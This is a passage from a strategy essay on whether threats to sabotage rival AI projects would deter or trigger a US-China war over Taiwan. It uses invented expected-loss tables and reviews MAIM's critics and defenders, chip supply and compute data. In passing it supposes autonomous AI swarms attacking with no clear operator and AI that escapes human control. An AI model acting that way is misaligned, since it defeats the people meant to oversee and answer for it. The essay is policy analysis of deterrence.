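Whether a sabotage option would keep the peace depends on how it compares with Beijing's other options. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders rate the harm from American domination at 100 and think it is 50% likely if they do nothing. Attacking Taiwan would do China 20 units of harm and reduce the chance of domination to 20%. Sabotage, here meaning cyberattacks and covert interference with American AI projects, would do 2 units of harm and reduce the chance only to 30%. It would also carry a 10% risk of an unwanted war, which would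 do 40 units of harm.

| Option | Direct cost | Expected loss from domination | Expected loss from an unwanted war | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Attack Taiwan | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Sabotage | 2 | 30 | 4 | 36 |

If sabotage were impossible, Beijing would attack Taiwan, because its expected loss would be 40 if it attacked and 50 if it did not. Since sabotage is possible, Beijing does not attack, even though an attack would do more to prevent American domination. The chance of war falls from 100% to 10%. A threat that worked without any sabotage would be better still. If American companies gave up the most alarming research to avoid sabotage, and this cut the chance of domination to 30%, Beijing's expected loss would be only 30.

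The expected loss from sabotage is only 4 points lower than from an attack on Taiwan. If the risk of an unwanted war is above 20%, that loss exceeds the 40 points expected from an attack, and Beijing prefers to attack. Delaney's estimates suggest that a risk this high is possible. He gives about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war if Chinese sabotage delayed its AI by six months or more. In the other 40% of cases, the United States might keep building while under attack, but if half of them led to war, the risk would be 20%.

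The result also reverses if sabotage doesn't cut the chance of domination from 50% to 34% or less. Occasional nuisance attacks would not be enough. If American developers hardened their projects, Beijing could fall short even if its hackers were as good as before.

Third, the result reverses if Beijing places enough value on Taiwan itself. The table includes only an attack's effect in slowing American AI, but a successful attack would also bring unification. If Beijing values that gain at more than 4, its expected loss from attacking falls below 36 and it attacks. Domination is a loss of 100 on the same scale, so Beijing could easily value the island that highly.

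China's restraint so far doesn't settle how much it would gain from unification. If its losses from an attack would be 20 and American AI poses no threat, Beijing stays at peace as long as it values unification at less than 20. So the gain could be between 4 and 20, a range in which Beijing would not invade for the island alone but would invade if it also feared American AI, even with sabotage available.

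Taiwan's defences therefore still matter, because a sabotage option is more likely to replace an invasion if China already expects heavy losses from invading. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, analyses what deterrence requires. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns about superintelligence. The paper uses American efforts to deter an invasion of Taiwan as an example, and argues that the threatened losses have to be large enough to offset the gains China would expect. If, for example, better defences raised China's losses in an attack from 20 to 30, Beijing would have to value unification at more than 14 before it preferred an attack to sabotage.

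Smaller changes can have the same effect if they happen together. With a 15% risk of an unwanted war and a 32% chance of domination remaining after sabotage, the expected loss from sabotage is 40, the same as from an attack. An attack on Taiwan would also look better again if the harm from an unwanted war were above 80 instead of 40, perhaps because Beijing feared that the war would turn nuclear. That comparison would be misleading if an attack on Taiwan could turn nuclear as well, since the table puts the harm from an attack at only 20. If that harm were above 30, Beijing would rather do nothing than attack, and there would be no war for sabotage to prevent.

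The example also assumes that Beijing thinks domination is 50% likely. Let p be the chance it sees if it does nothing. Suppose that an attack on Taiwan always removes three-fifths of the danger and sabotage removes two-fifths, as in the table. The expected losses are then:

- 100p if Beijing does nothing
- 20 + 40p if it attacks Taiwan
- 6 + 60p if it sabotages American projects.

Beijing does nothing if p is below 15%, sabotages rival AI projects if p is between 15% and 70%, and attacks Taiwan if p is above 70%. Without the sabotage option, it would attack once p was above about 33%. The option therefore prevents a war if p is between 33% and 70%. If p is between 15% and 33%, the option makes war more likely, because Beijing would otherwise have done nothing and now runs a 10% risk of an unwanted war. Above 70%, the option makes no difference, because sabotage leaves too much of the danger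 in place.

With these numbers, having the option of sabotage lowers the chance of war by 90 percentage points when Beijing is strongly frightened and raises it by 10 when Beijing is mildly frightened. It reduces the overall risk of war as long as mild fear is less than nine times as likely as strong fear. Since China's leaders don't seem convinced that superintelligence is near, mild fear could be more likely than that, at least for now. Whether the fear is strong or mild, inspection would help if it persuaded Beijing that the chance of domination was below 15%. Beijing would then have no reason to attack either the data centres or Taiwan.

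### What Washington would have to accept

In this example, Taiwan is safer because China can disable American AI projects. If American companies protected their data centres so well that sabotage left a 45% chance of domination, the expected loss from sabotage would be 51. Beijing would attack Taiwan instead, at an expected loss of 40. A purely defensive measure by the United States would have made an invasion more likely.

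To protect Taiwan this way, the United States would have to leave its own AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. A Cold War precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. If neither country could shield itself from retaliation, neither could hope to gain by striking first. Under a similar restraint for AI, neither the United States nor China would make its projects impossible to sabotage.

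On the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks argued against trying to make American AI companies secure enough to keep out a superpower. He said this would take many years and might require companies to dismiss their Chinese researchers or put all staff through security clearance, which would make them less competitive. He also thought it would make relations between the United States and China less stable. He cited as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, whose members allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their own territory.

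Delaney similarly argues that, for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, the United States should not aim for security level 5, the highest level on RAND's scale for protecting AI models. Weaker security would let China see more of the American projects and make its cyberattacks more effective, so it would have less need for missiles. Someone who preferred an American race would instead want strong security, hardened data centres and a firm commitment to retaliate. A government can't fully follow both policies, so it must decide whether it cares more about staying ahead or about giving China an alternative to war.

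Arms-control treaties show that rivals sometimes agree to leave themselves exposed, but MAIM would require more of them. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, each side accepted a vulnerability that it hoped the other would never use. Under MAIM, the United States would have to leave its AI projects open to sabotage that China might actually carry out, perhaps several times. The United States also has more to lose if it is ahead in AI, whereas in 1972 both countries could already destroy each other. Washington eventually left the 1972 treaty in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. An American president who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything would have little reason to sign something similar.

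Washington could also leave its projects vulnerable without deciding to. In March 2025 Hendrycks described American AI companies as "basically an open book" to Chinese spies because their security was weak. Such vulnerability may give China an alternative to war for a while, but China can't rely on it, because the companies could fix their security at any time. If Chinese leaders expected that, they would have a reason to sabotage American projects while they still could, and to reconsider war over Taiwan once they couldn't. To reduce the risk of war for long, the two governments would need to agree on limits to hardening their projects against sabotage and be able to check each other's compliance.

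## The case that sabotage threats add a way for war to start

The United States and China have no agreement to limit hardening, so for now any threat to sabotage AI projects would have to work without one. Critics of MAIM think such threats would make war more likely. They write mainly about AI and nuclear deterrence and say little about Taiwan, so several of the steps from sabotage to a war over the island are inferences from their arguments.

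### Coercion and false alarms

In their RAND critique of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals only want to keep a balance of power. They add that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war.

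Whether a victim retaliates will depend on how its government views the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now see AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. MAIM requires nearly the reverse. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but attitudes could change faster in one country than in another. If Beijing came to see a huge training run as an act of war while Washington still saw it as ordinary business, Beijing would regard sabotaging it as self-defence and Washington would regard the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

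The RAND critics also expect false alarms. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats their warning that nobody could easily tell when a rival's AI had become dangerous. Each government would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" could follow. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, because American companies advance in small steps and no single step seems worth a war. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) mainly objects that governments can't observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. Because waiting for a clear sign may mean acting too late, a government may attack a project that posed no threat.

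Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck it could then block any strike. He gives this as a reason threats would not stop a determined racer. The same possibility makes threats more dangerous, because it gives the leading state reason to speed up once a rival has threatened it, and gives the rival reason to strike early on weak evidence.

Some of these objections conflict. Mazarr says the threat isn't credible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If they are right, China will not attempt serious sabotage, so such sabotage will not start a war. An empty threat can lead to war only if the government that makes it misjudges its effect. Beijing might announce a red line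 expecting Washington to respect it, watch an American company cross it, and then attack to avoid looking weak. But its past "final warnings" suggest that it can also let a threat lapse.

Mazarr's figure of hundreds of targets may also be too high. An attacker would need to hit that many to destroy the American AI industry, but might be able to interrupt a single attempt at recursion by disabling only the few data centres running it.

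### Retaliation near Taiwan

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a victim of sabotage may retaliate with something much worse. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. They don't say where a conventional response would fall, but it might fall around Taiwan, judging from where each country is strong and what it cares about.

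If the United States sabotaged a Chinese AI project, China could reply with cyberattacks. It could also blockade Taiwan or seize one of the small outlying islands that Taiwan governs, because its conventional forces are stronger near its own coast than near American territory. Either move would alarm the American companies that need Taiwanese chips and bring Beijing closer to the control of Taiwan it already wanted. If China chose a blockade, the United States might have to decide whether to send warships through it or accept it.

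Suppose China sabotaged an American project. The United States could attack Chinese data centres in return, but if it is ahead in AI, it has more to lose from a long exchange of such attacks. Washington might instead do something Beijing would mind more, such as selling Taiwan better weapons or moving forces closer to the island. China's leaders could see this as a step towards Taiwan's permanent separation and start a preventive war over the island before the weapons or forces arrived.

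Even mild sabotage could become dangerous if repeated, as MAIM allows. If each incident had a 3% chance of leading to war, the cumulative chance would pass 10% with the fourth incident and reach about 26% with the tenth. Governments have usually not gone to war over cyberattacks, so 3% may be too high. But a victim that ignores the first attack has reason to expect more, which gives it a motive to punish an attacker harshly as a deterrent.

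A state that retaliated for sabotage might punish the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney expect that advanced AI could imitate another state's coding style and methods, and that an autonomous swarm of AI systems might attack with no clear operator. Even if sabotage deters when no one can trace it, as Hendrycks and Khoja reply, the victim could still guess who did it and be wrong. If an American training run failed mysteriously while Chinese ships were exercising near Taiwan, officials in Washington would probably suspect China even if Russia or a software fault was responsible. Russia has a weak AI programme of its own, so it would have a motive for sabotage and might be glad to see China blamed.

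Hendrycks and Khoja also defend MAIM by arguing that a vague red line can deter. They point out that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no one has taken down the American power grid. But the same red line would discourage some of the sabotage that MAIM depends on, because an American president might see little difference between a power plant that serves a data centre and the rest of the grid. The separate plants that Hendrycks proposes would help if both governments agreed beforehand to treat an attack on them as less serious than an attack on the grid.

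### Sabotage mistaken for the first move of a war

The critics worry that governments could misjudge how far a rival's AI has come. Governments could also misread the purpose of an attack. None of the critics discussed here applies this second point to Taiwan, but it applies fairly directly.

A Chinese military about to invade Taiwan would want to delay the American response, and cyberattacks on American power and computing are an obvious way to do it. Sabotage of an American AI project would hit some of the same targets, so the US could mistake it for the start of an invasion. Similarly, an American attack on Chinese data centres might look like an attempt to blind China's forces before American ships came to Taiwan's aid. Hackers also have to break into a system well before they disable it, and a victim who finds them there can't tell whether they were preparing to sabotage an AI project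 or to fight a war.

How alarming such an attack would be depends on how often similar attacks happen for other reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that American officials see a 1% chance in a given month that China is about to invade Taiwan. They expect a cyberattack on data centres and their power supply before 80% of invasions, and in only 0.5% of months without one. When the attack comes, the chance of an invasion rises to

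(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 62%

If AI sabotage were common enough that such attacks occurred in 5% of ordinary months, the figure would be only about 14%. The first acts of sabotage, while such attacks were still rare, would therefore be the easiest to mistake for an invasion. This favours MAIM's open escalation ladder, because officials who had discussed sabotage in advance would have another explanation for the attacks.

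Timing could undo much of that benefit. If Chinese military exercises had already raised the officials' estimate from 1% to 5%, an attack would raise it to about 46%, even with sabotage as common as before. Once sabotage became routine, China could also use it to hide the start of an invasion. American commanders might therefore put their forces on alert after every incident, and Chinese commanders would have to interpret each alert.

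### Sabotage that fails

A failed attack shows the victim what the attacker intends and leaves the feared project running. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work reliably. Cyberattacks alone might not stop a project, companies can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere, and newer methods may spread the work over many sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja allow for "sober next steps" after such a failure. So both the critics and the defenders accept that sabotage might fail, and the defenders accept that something graver could follow. The idea that this would be an attack on Taiwan is again an inference. If Chinese hackers could no longer reach the American projects, China could still fire missiles at data centres on American soil, or attack Taiwan to cut off the chips that future data centres need. Its leaders might think a war over an island off their own coast was the less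 reckless choice.

In the worked example, a Chinese leadership without a sabotage option attacks Taiwan once it thinks the chance of domination is above about 33%. A failed sabotage campaign would remove that option and probably also raise the leadership's estimate of that chance, since Washington would have a grievance and a reason to hurry.

Washington might then harden its projects and commit itself to massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, who add concealment to that strategy, call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear red lines and escalation ladders. The strategy would leave Beijing with less knowledge of American AI and fewer ways to slow it.

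MAIM's supporters would expect Washington to negotiate before things went that far. Delaney was less sure of this in the IAPS article, and domestic politics could make negotiation even less likely. He and Wildeford note that critics at home could portray talks held under threat as giving in to blackmail. An American president might refuse a bargain better than war because voters would punish him for taking it.

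### Whether the race itself is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that all these criticisms are really about the race to superintelligence, which they say would push governments into early or mistaken attacks whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. The original paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also starts from the worry that AI itself could raise the odds of a war between great powers.

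TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* offers some support for this. It describes a simulated crisis played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. Although no one had sabotaged anything, the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. That was the moderator's judgement, however, and is better evidence of what the game's designers expected than of what China would do.

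Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think the race could lead to preventive war. In *Against racing to AGI* they list it among five catastrophic risks, and they think it especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. The remedy they favour most is cooperation, "perhaps" combined with deterrence, but only if governments craft the deterrence carefully.

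Root's models of the race offer some support to both sides. Adding "wonder weapons" to the game made the competition less stable even without strikes, and letting players launch pre-emptive strikes made it less stable still. Repeated play also increased the instability, which is a little surprising because repetition often helps rivals cooperate. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when the model included shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that escapes control. The models compare a world where strikes are possible with one where they aren't, so they don't show what changes when governments announce in advance which strikes they would make.

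Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments would have motives for sabotage without MAIM, but this doesn't show that MAIM would make sabotage less dangerous. Their case that it would relies on safeguards such as the escalation ladder and inspection. They say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Governments could therefore start making threats within weeks, years before inspections begin.

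### Adding up the two risks

Both claims can be true at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a preventive war over Taiwan during the whole AI race is 4% if nobody can sabotage rival projects and 1% if they can. If governments carry out sabotage in 30% of cases, and 10% of those cases become wars, sabotage adds 3 percentage points, which brings the total chance of war back to 4%.

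In general, sabotage lowers the total risk only if it removes more preventive war than it adds:

fall in the chance of preventive war > chance of sabotage × chance that sabotage becomes war

| Situation | Preventive war | Sabotage happens | Sabotage becomes war | Total chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage impossible | 4% | 0% | – | 4% |
| Sabotage possible | 1% | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| Sabotage possible and well understood | 1% | 30% | 5% | 2.5% |
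| Sabotage possible on a hair trigger | 1% | 50% | 10% | 6% |

If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage will be possible whatever anyone recommends, governments can't choose the world in the first row. They start from the second row, and MAIM moves them either to the third, as its defenders hope, or to the fourth, as Mazarr fears. The disagreement is then about whether openly discussed threats make sabotage rarer and milder or make governments quicker to use it.

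*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) uses the idea behind MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI's effect on deterrence. If the fear of superintelligence is mostly hype, it is unlikely to cause a preventive war. Sabotage threats would then do little to reduce that risk, and even a small chance of escalation would cancel the gain.

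The total also combines wars that reach Taiwan with wars that don't. If only half of the wars that grew out of sabotage reached the island, the chance of a war over Taiwan in the second row would be 2.5%, down from 4%, but the United States and China would be as likely to fight each other as before.

### Strikes and talks in 2026

Most writers on MAIM imagine China sabotaging American AI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes, also covers the possibility of the United States sabotaging Chinese AI. The report examines how AGI would affect the rivalry between the two countries, leaving aside whether and when it will arrive. According to the South China Morning Post, Stokes considers a scenario in which China makes a surprise breakthrough and is about to reach AGI first. He wants the US government to study how it could prevent this by diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack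 or force, including preventive strikes on Chinese data centres. Officials would have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the danger of a general war.

Stokes asks for a study of such strikes and does not recommend one now. Even so, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, told the newspaper that striking data centres over what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness". China, the target Stokes imagines, has the larger forces around Taiwan, which makes retaliation near the island easier to picture.

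In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This shows that a state will attack data centres, but it is little evidence of whether such an attack would start a war, because the fighting had already begun.

In a real emergency, leaders might skip the careful study that Stokes wants. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government during an imagined AGI crisis. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. MAIM rests on the same belief. Leaders who hold it strongly enough to make sabotage threats may also be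 the most inclined to act hastily.

Stokes has also argued for talks. In an article listed in CNAS's digest *Sharper* (2026), he and Daniel Remler urged Trump to discuss military AI with Xi and agree on measures to prevent accidents. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that AI safety should be an important topic at any high-level meeting. It gave cyber operations and autonomous weapons as examples of risks that could spread from one country to others.

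The two governments did take up the subject when Xi visited Washington in September. The United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A day later, China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange is due by November, so the dialogue is still untested.

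An incident channel would help most if one government needed to ask quickly whether an attack on a data centre was the start of something larger. It would also help if the attacker was an AI system that neither government controlled. It would help less with deliberate covert sabotage, because the government responsible would deny it, and a denial that later proved false would make the channel useless in the next crisis.

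### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr wants to replace sabotage threats with a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Washington and Beijing would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and protect its society and its AI industry against attack. He proposes dispersing, hiding and hardening parts of that industry.

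He argues that nuclear peace during the Cold War came from each side's certainty that the other could still retaliate after a first strike, and that MAIM reverses this by making the first strike the policy. His argument also relies on a forecast that superintelligence will come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country mastery over the other.

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, has a similar aim. They want a more resilient AI industry, and armed forces that can counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons before the rival is tempted into aggression. They would try to keep America's options open however AI develops, without trying to change the pace of AI progress.

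Neither Mazarr's essay nor the abstract of the Rideout paper discusses Taiwan, but resilience could do much to protect it without requiring anyone to make threats. If American companies had enough chips from elsewhere to withstand the loss of Taiwan's, attacking the island would do little to slow them. As in the earlier version of Fearon's model, an attacker gains little from a war that probably won't halt its rival's rise.

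Hardening the data centres themselves is more troublesome. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation". The comparison with nuclear weapons supports their warning. Hiding a missile submarine protects a government's ability to punish an attack, whereas hiding a data centre may protect the thing its rival fears.

Mazarr can answer that the rival has little to fear if AI develops gradually and both countries keep up. That is plausible if he is right about gradual progress, and sabotage threats would then add danger for almost no benefit. But if recursive self-improvement opened a wide gap within months, a hidden and hardened American project would leave Beijing with few options short of war. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and trusts that gradual progress would be obvious enough to calm leaders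 on both sides. He reads the evidence as showing that neither government currently expects a sudden defeat.

Mazarr's assurances have limits too. Even if Beijing believed a promise not to attack Chinese data centres, the promise wouldn't limit what a much stronger United States might later demand over Taiwan. Mazarr admits there is too little trust for promises alone to work, and he wants the United States to show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities. He also wants each side to feel sure that the other couldn't suddenly impose its will. China can hardly feel sure of this while American export controls keep the best chips out of its reach. Hendrycks, who disagrees with Mazarr about nearly everything else here, has warned that a total ban on chips could eventually encourage an invasion.

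The military half of the Rideout strategy could make a Chinese attack on Taiwan less likely or more likely. If China gained a temporary edge from AI-guided weapons, American countermeasures would make it less tempted to use them in the Taiwan Strait. But if those countermeasures improved every year, China would also have a stronger motive to attack before an invasion became harder.

The danger would depend heavily on the order in which the United States took these steps. If it secured its data centres first and still depended on Taiwan's fabs, China would lose the milder way of slowing American AI but could still slow it by attacking the island. If it first built up other sources of chips, an attack would do much less to slow AI, and Chinese hackers could still reach the data centres. American companies can tighten their security much faster than TSMC can build factories in Arizona, so the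 United States is likely to secure its data centres first, which is the more dangerous order.

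## How sabotage compares with cutting off Taiwan's chips

Sabotage and an attack on Taiwan would slow American AI in such different ways that sabotage might be a good replacement in some circumstances and no replacement in others. The worked example of Beijing's choices left out this difference and assumed that sabotage could do most of what an attack would do.

The table compares sabotage, by cyberattack or covert interference, with an attack that stops Taiwan's chip production. Missiles could damage data centres more than hackers could, but firing them at the United States might harm China as much as a war over Taiwan.

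| | Cutting off Taiwan's chips | Sabotaging American projects |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Months, because companies keep the chips they have | Days or weeks, if hackers already have access |
| How much American AI it hits | Everything that needs new chips | Only the projects or data centres China chooses |
| Knowledge of the projects required | Almost none | Which project matters, where it runs and how far it has come |
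| Duration | Probably years | Days to months for each attack, so China would have to repeat it |
| Cost to China | A large war and the loss of Taiwanese chips | Small at first, with a risk of retaliation |
| In five years | Weaker, if the Arizona plants open as planned | Weaker, if American companies harden their projects |

### What a cutoff would take away

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that "virtually all" of the advanced chips behind leading AI models come from Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona plants have not changed this much. Wccftech, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that the plants had made a first batch of 20,000 wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. The batch included Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, but also chips for AMD and Apple.

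Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. TweakTown's *NVIDIA to send Arizona Blackwell chips back to Taiwan for final assembly* reported that an American packaging plant was expected in 2027 or 2028. Until one opens, a war over Taiwan would also leave Arizona's AI chips unfinished, unless another company could package them.

TSMC is trying to speed up its Arizona expansion. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reported that the second Arizona fab would start receiving tools in the third quarter of 2026 and produce advanced chips in 2027, a year earlier than planned. TSMC's current plans for Arizona include six fabs and two packaging plants, and in July 2026 it announced plans to build several more of each.

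A cutoff would not affect installed compute, the AI chips that a country already has running. Installed compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, together needing over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). *Largest AI Data Center*, a reposted analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the total at 20.2 million by the end of March.

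How much a cutoff would hurt depends on how fast this stock would otherwise have grown. Let g be the factor by which it would grow in a year, and h the share of new chips that comes from outside Taiwan. Without a cutoff, the stock grows from 1 to g. With one, only a share h of the increase arrives, so after a year companies have

1 + h(g − 1)

times today's stock. If g is 2.5 and h is 0.2, they have 1.3 times as much compute as today, when they would have had 2.5 times as much.

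Epoch AI's data allow a better estimate of g. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and a separate Epoch AI analysis finds that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the stock at the end of 2024 was one unit, it was three units a year later, so companies added two units in 2025. If they add 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock will grow by five units to eight. Dividing eight by three gives a g of about 2.7 for 2026. These figures are for the whole world, used here as a stand-in for the United States.

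A value of h close to zero is realistic until TSMC or another company can package Arizona's chips in the United States. The table also includes higher values, which might apply later in the decade.

| Share of new chips from outside Taiwan | Stock after a year's cutoff (2.7 without it) | Growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 12 months |
| 5% | 1.09 | 11 months |
| 20% | 1.34 | 8 to 9 months |
| 50% | 1.85 | 4 to 5 months |

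The last column shows how many months the cutoff sets companies back. At 20%, for example, they end the year with 1.34 times today's stock. They would have reached that in three and a half months of normal growth, so they have lost eight and a half months.

A longer cutoff does much more damage. If additions to the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would reach 6.8 times today's level after two years. If a cutoff left only the 5% of supply that comes from elsewhere, it would reach 1.3 times today's level. Estimates of how long the shortage would last vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post whose author disclaims expertise on China, cites one estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

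The damage would also start slowly. Even if no new chips arrived, American companies would have 8% less compute after one month than they would have had otherwise, 22% less after three months and 63% less after a year. In practice, the loss in the first months would be smaller, because chips that had already left Taiwan would still be reaching data centres.

Cutting off Taiwan's chips might hardly affect a leading AI company at first. Epoch AI points out that the top AI laboratories don't use much of the world's AI compute today. If chips became scarce, those laboratories could outbid other users for the existing ones, or the American government could direct chips to them. Search engines, advertising systems and smaller companies would then bear most of the shortage, while the AI projects China feared would be among the first to get chips.

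### Whether China would come out ahead

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an invasion of Taiwan could reverse the West's lead in AI chips. The forum post on war timelines presents this outcome as less certain. In its forecast, the United States would stop selling chips to China once a war began and would crack down on smuggling. American companies would still have their larger stock of chips, whatever Intel could make, and TSMC's Arizona output if they could get it packaged. China would also lose some of its supply, because it too depends on Taiwan for much of its compute.

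Current chip ownership supports the post's argument in the short run. Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute it could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. China had at most about two-fifths as much as those five, and probably far less, because the remaining 29% also includes other American companies and the rest of the world. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

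Suppose China has a fifth as much compute as the United States (an invented figure) and doubles its stock in a year with chips made at home. Without a war, the American lead grows from 5 times to almost 7 times, because American compute grows faster. If Taiwan's chips are cut off and the United States gets 5% of its usual supply from elsewhere, the lead shrinks to 2.7 times. That is a big change, but the United States is still well ahead. Even if China had started with two-fifths as much compute, it would not have caught up by the end of the year.

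In the same example, China adds 0.2 units of new supply during the year, while the United States adds less than 0.09. The warning that the lead could reverse is therefore true of new supply almost at once, but it would become true of the whole stock only if the cutoff lasted for years and Chinese fabs kept running. According to the post, the fabs might survive a war that wasn't mainly about AI, because the United States would have little other reason to bomb them.

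The post suggests that China could also use a blockade, or the seizure of some outlying islands, to gain leverage from Taiwan's chip production. Washington might then loosen its export controls or let China have some of the technology behind TSMC's fabs. Sabotage would slow American AI but wouldn't give China any chips. If Beijing cares more about getting compute for itself than about limiting how much the United States has, sabotage is a poor replacement for a blockade.

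Capturing the fabs intact would help China less than it might seem, because much of TSMC's advantage lies in its engineers. According to the post, China probably couldn't win their cooperation after a war or quickly train equally skilled engineers. In the post's view, a shooting war would probably destroy much of the island's manufacturing anyway, leaving everyone without it.

### What China would need to see

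China could cut off Taiwan's chips without knowing anything about particular American AI projects, but to sabotage one it would have to know which project mattered, where it ran and how far along it was. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can know these things well enough.

He worries most that the easiest things to observe may be the wrong ones to watch. A government can count a rival's chips and data centres, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much. DeepSeek says better algorithms helped it train its R1 model for much less than American companies spent on theirs. The model's release in January 2025 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. An intelligence agency that relied on counting chips could miss the next such advance.

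Arnold also thinks that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and that the work will spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying could itself raise tensions, since the access that reveals a rival's progress also lets a state steal its methods. Each government might also release false information to make its own AI look less advanced.

Observers could then overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. In another, American agencies fail to notice a powerful new model design until it is too late to respond.

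But whether sabotage can replace an attack on Taiwan depends on how well China can see American projects, and Arnold thinks its chances are fairly good. He calls security at Western laboratories "shockingly lax", although he sees some signs of improvement. American spies have a harder job, because Chinese companies have close ties to their government and China can watch its own citizens with few legal limits. Much of his case is therefore more relevant to whether Washington could rely on sabotage than to whether Beijing could.

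Some of the information China needs is public. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to follow 86 data-centre sites, which it estimates hold 44% of the world's AI compute. Chinese intelligence agencies can presumably learn more. But a satellite image doesn't show whether a building's chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next AI system.

Sabotaging American AI projects is harder because their developers rent compute. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A developer's work may be spread across many buildings, each shared with many other customers. China would probably need an informant inside the developer or access to its network to find the right chips. Without that knowledge, an attack on a building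 might interrupt thousands of ordinary businesses while the project China feared kept running elsewhere.

Beijing can't sabotage a project it can't find, but it could still cut off Taiwan's chips. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that hidden projects would be a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, but that doesn't make sabotage a better replacement for war.

### Whether there would be time to act

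Suppose China can see the right project. It still has to act before the project is finished. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond permitted levels of AI its "breakout time". Sabotage can prevent a breakout only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to attack < breakout time

If Chinese agents need two months to confirm that a recursion has begun, their leaders need two weeks to decide and their hackers need another two weeks, China's response takes three months. It can then stop a recursion that takes six months but not one that takes six weeks, even if every attack succeeds.

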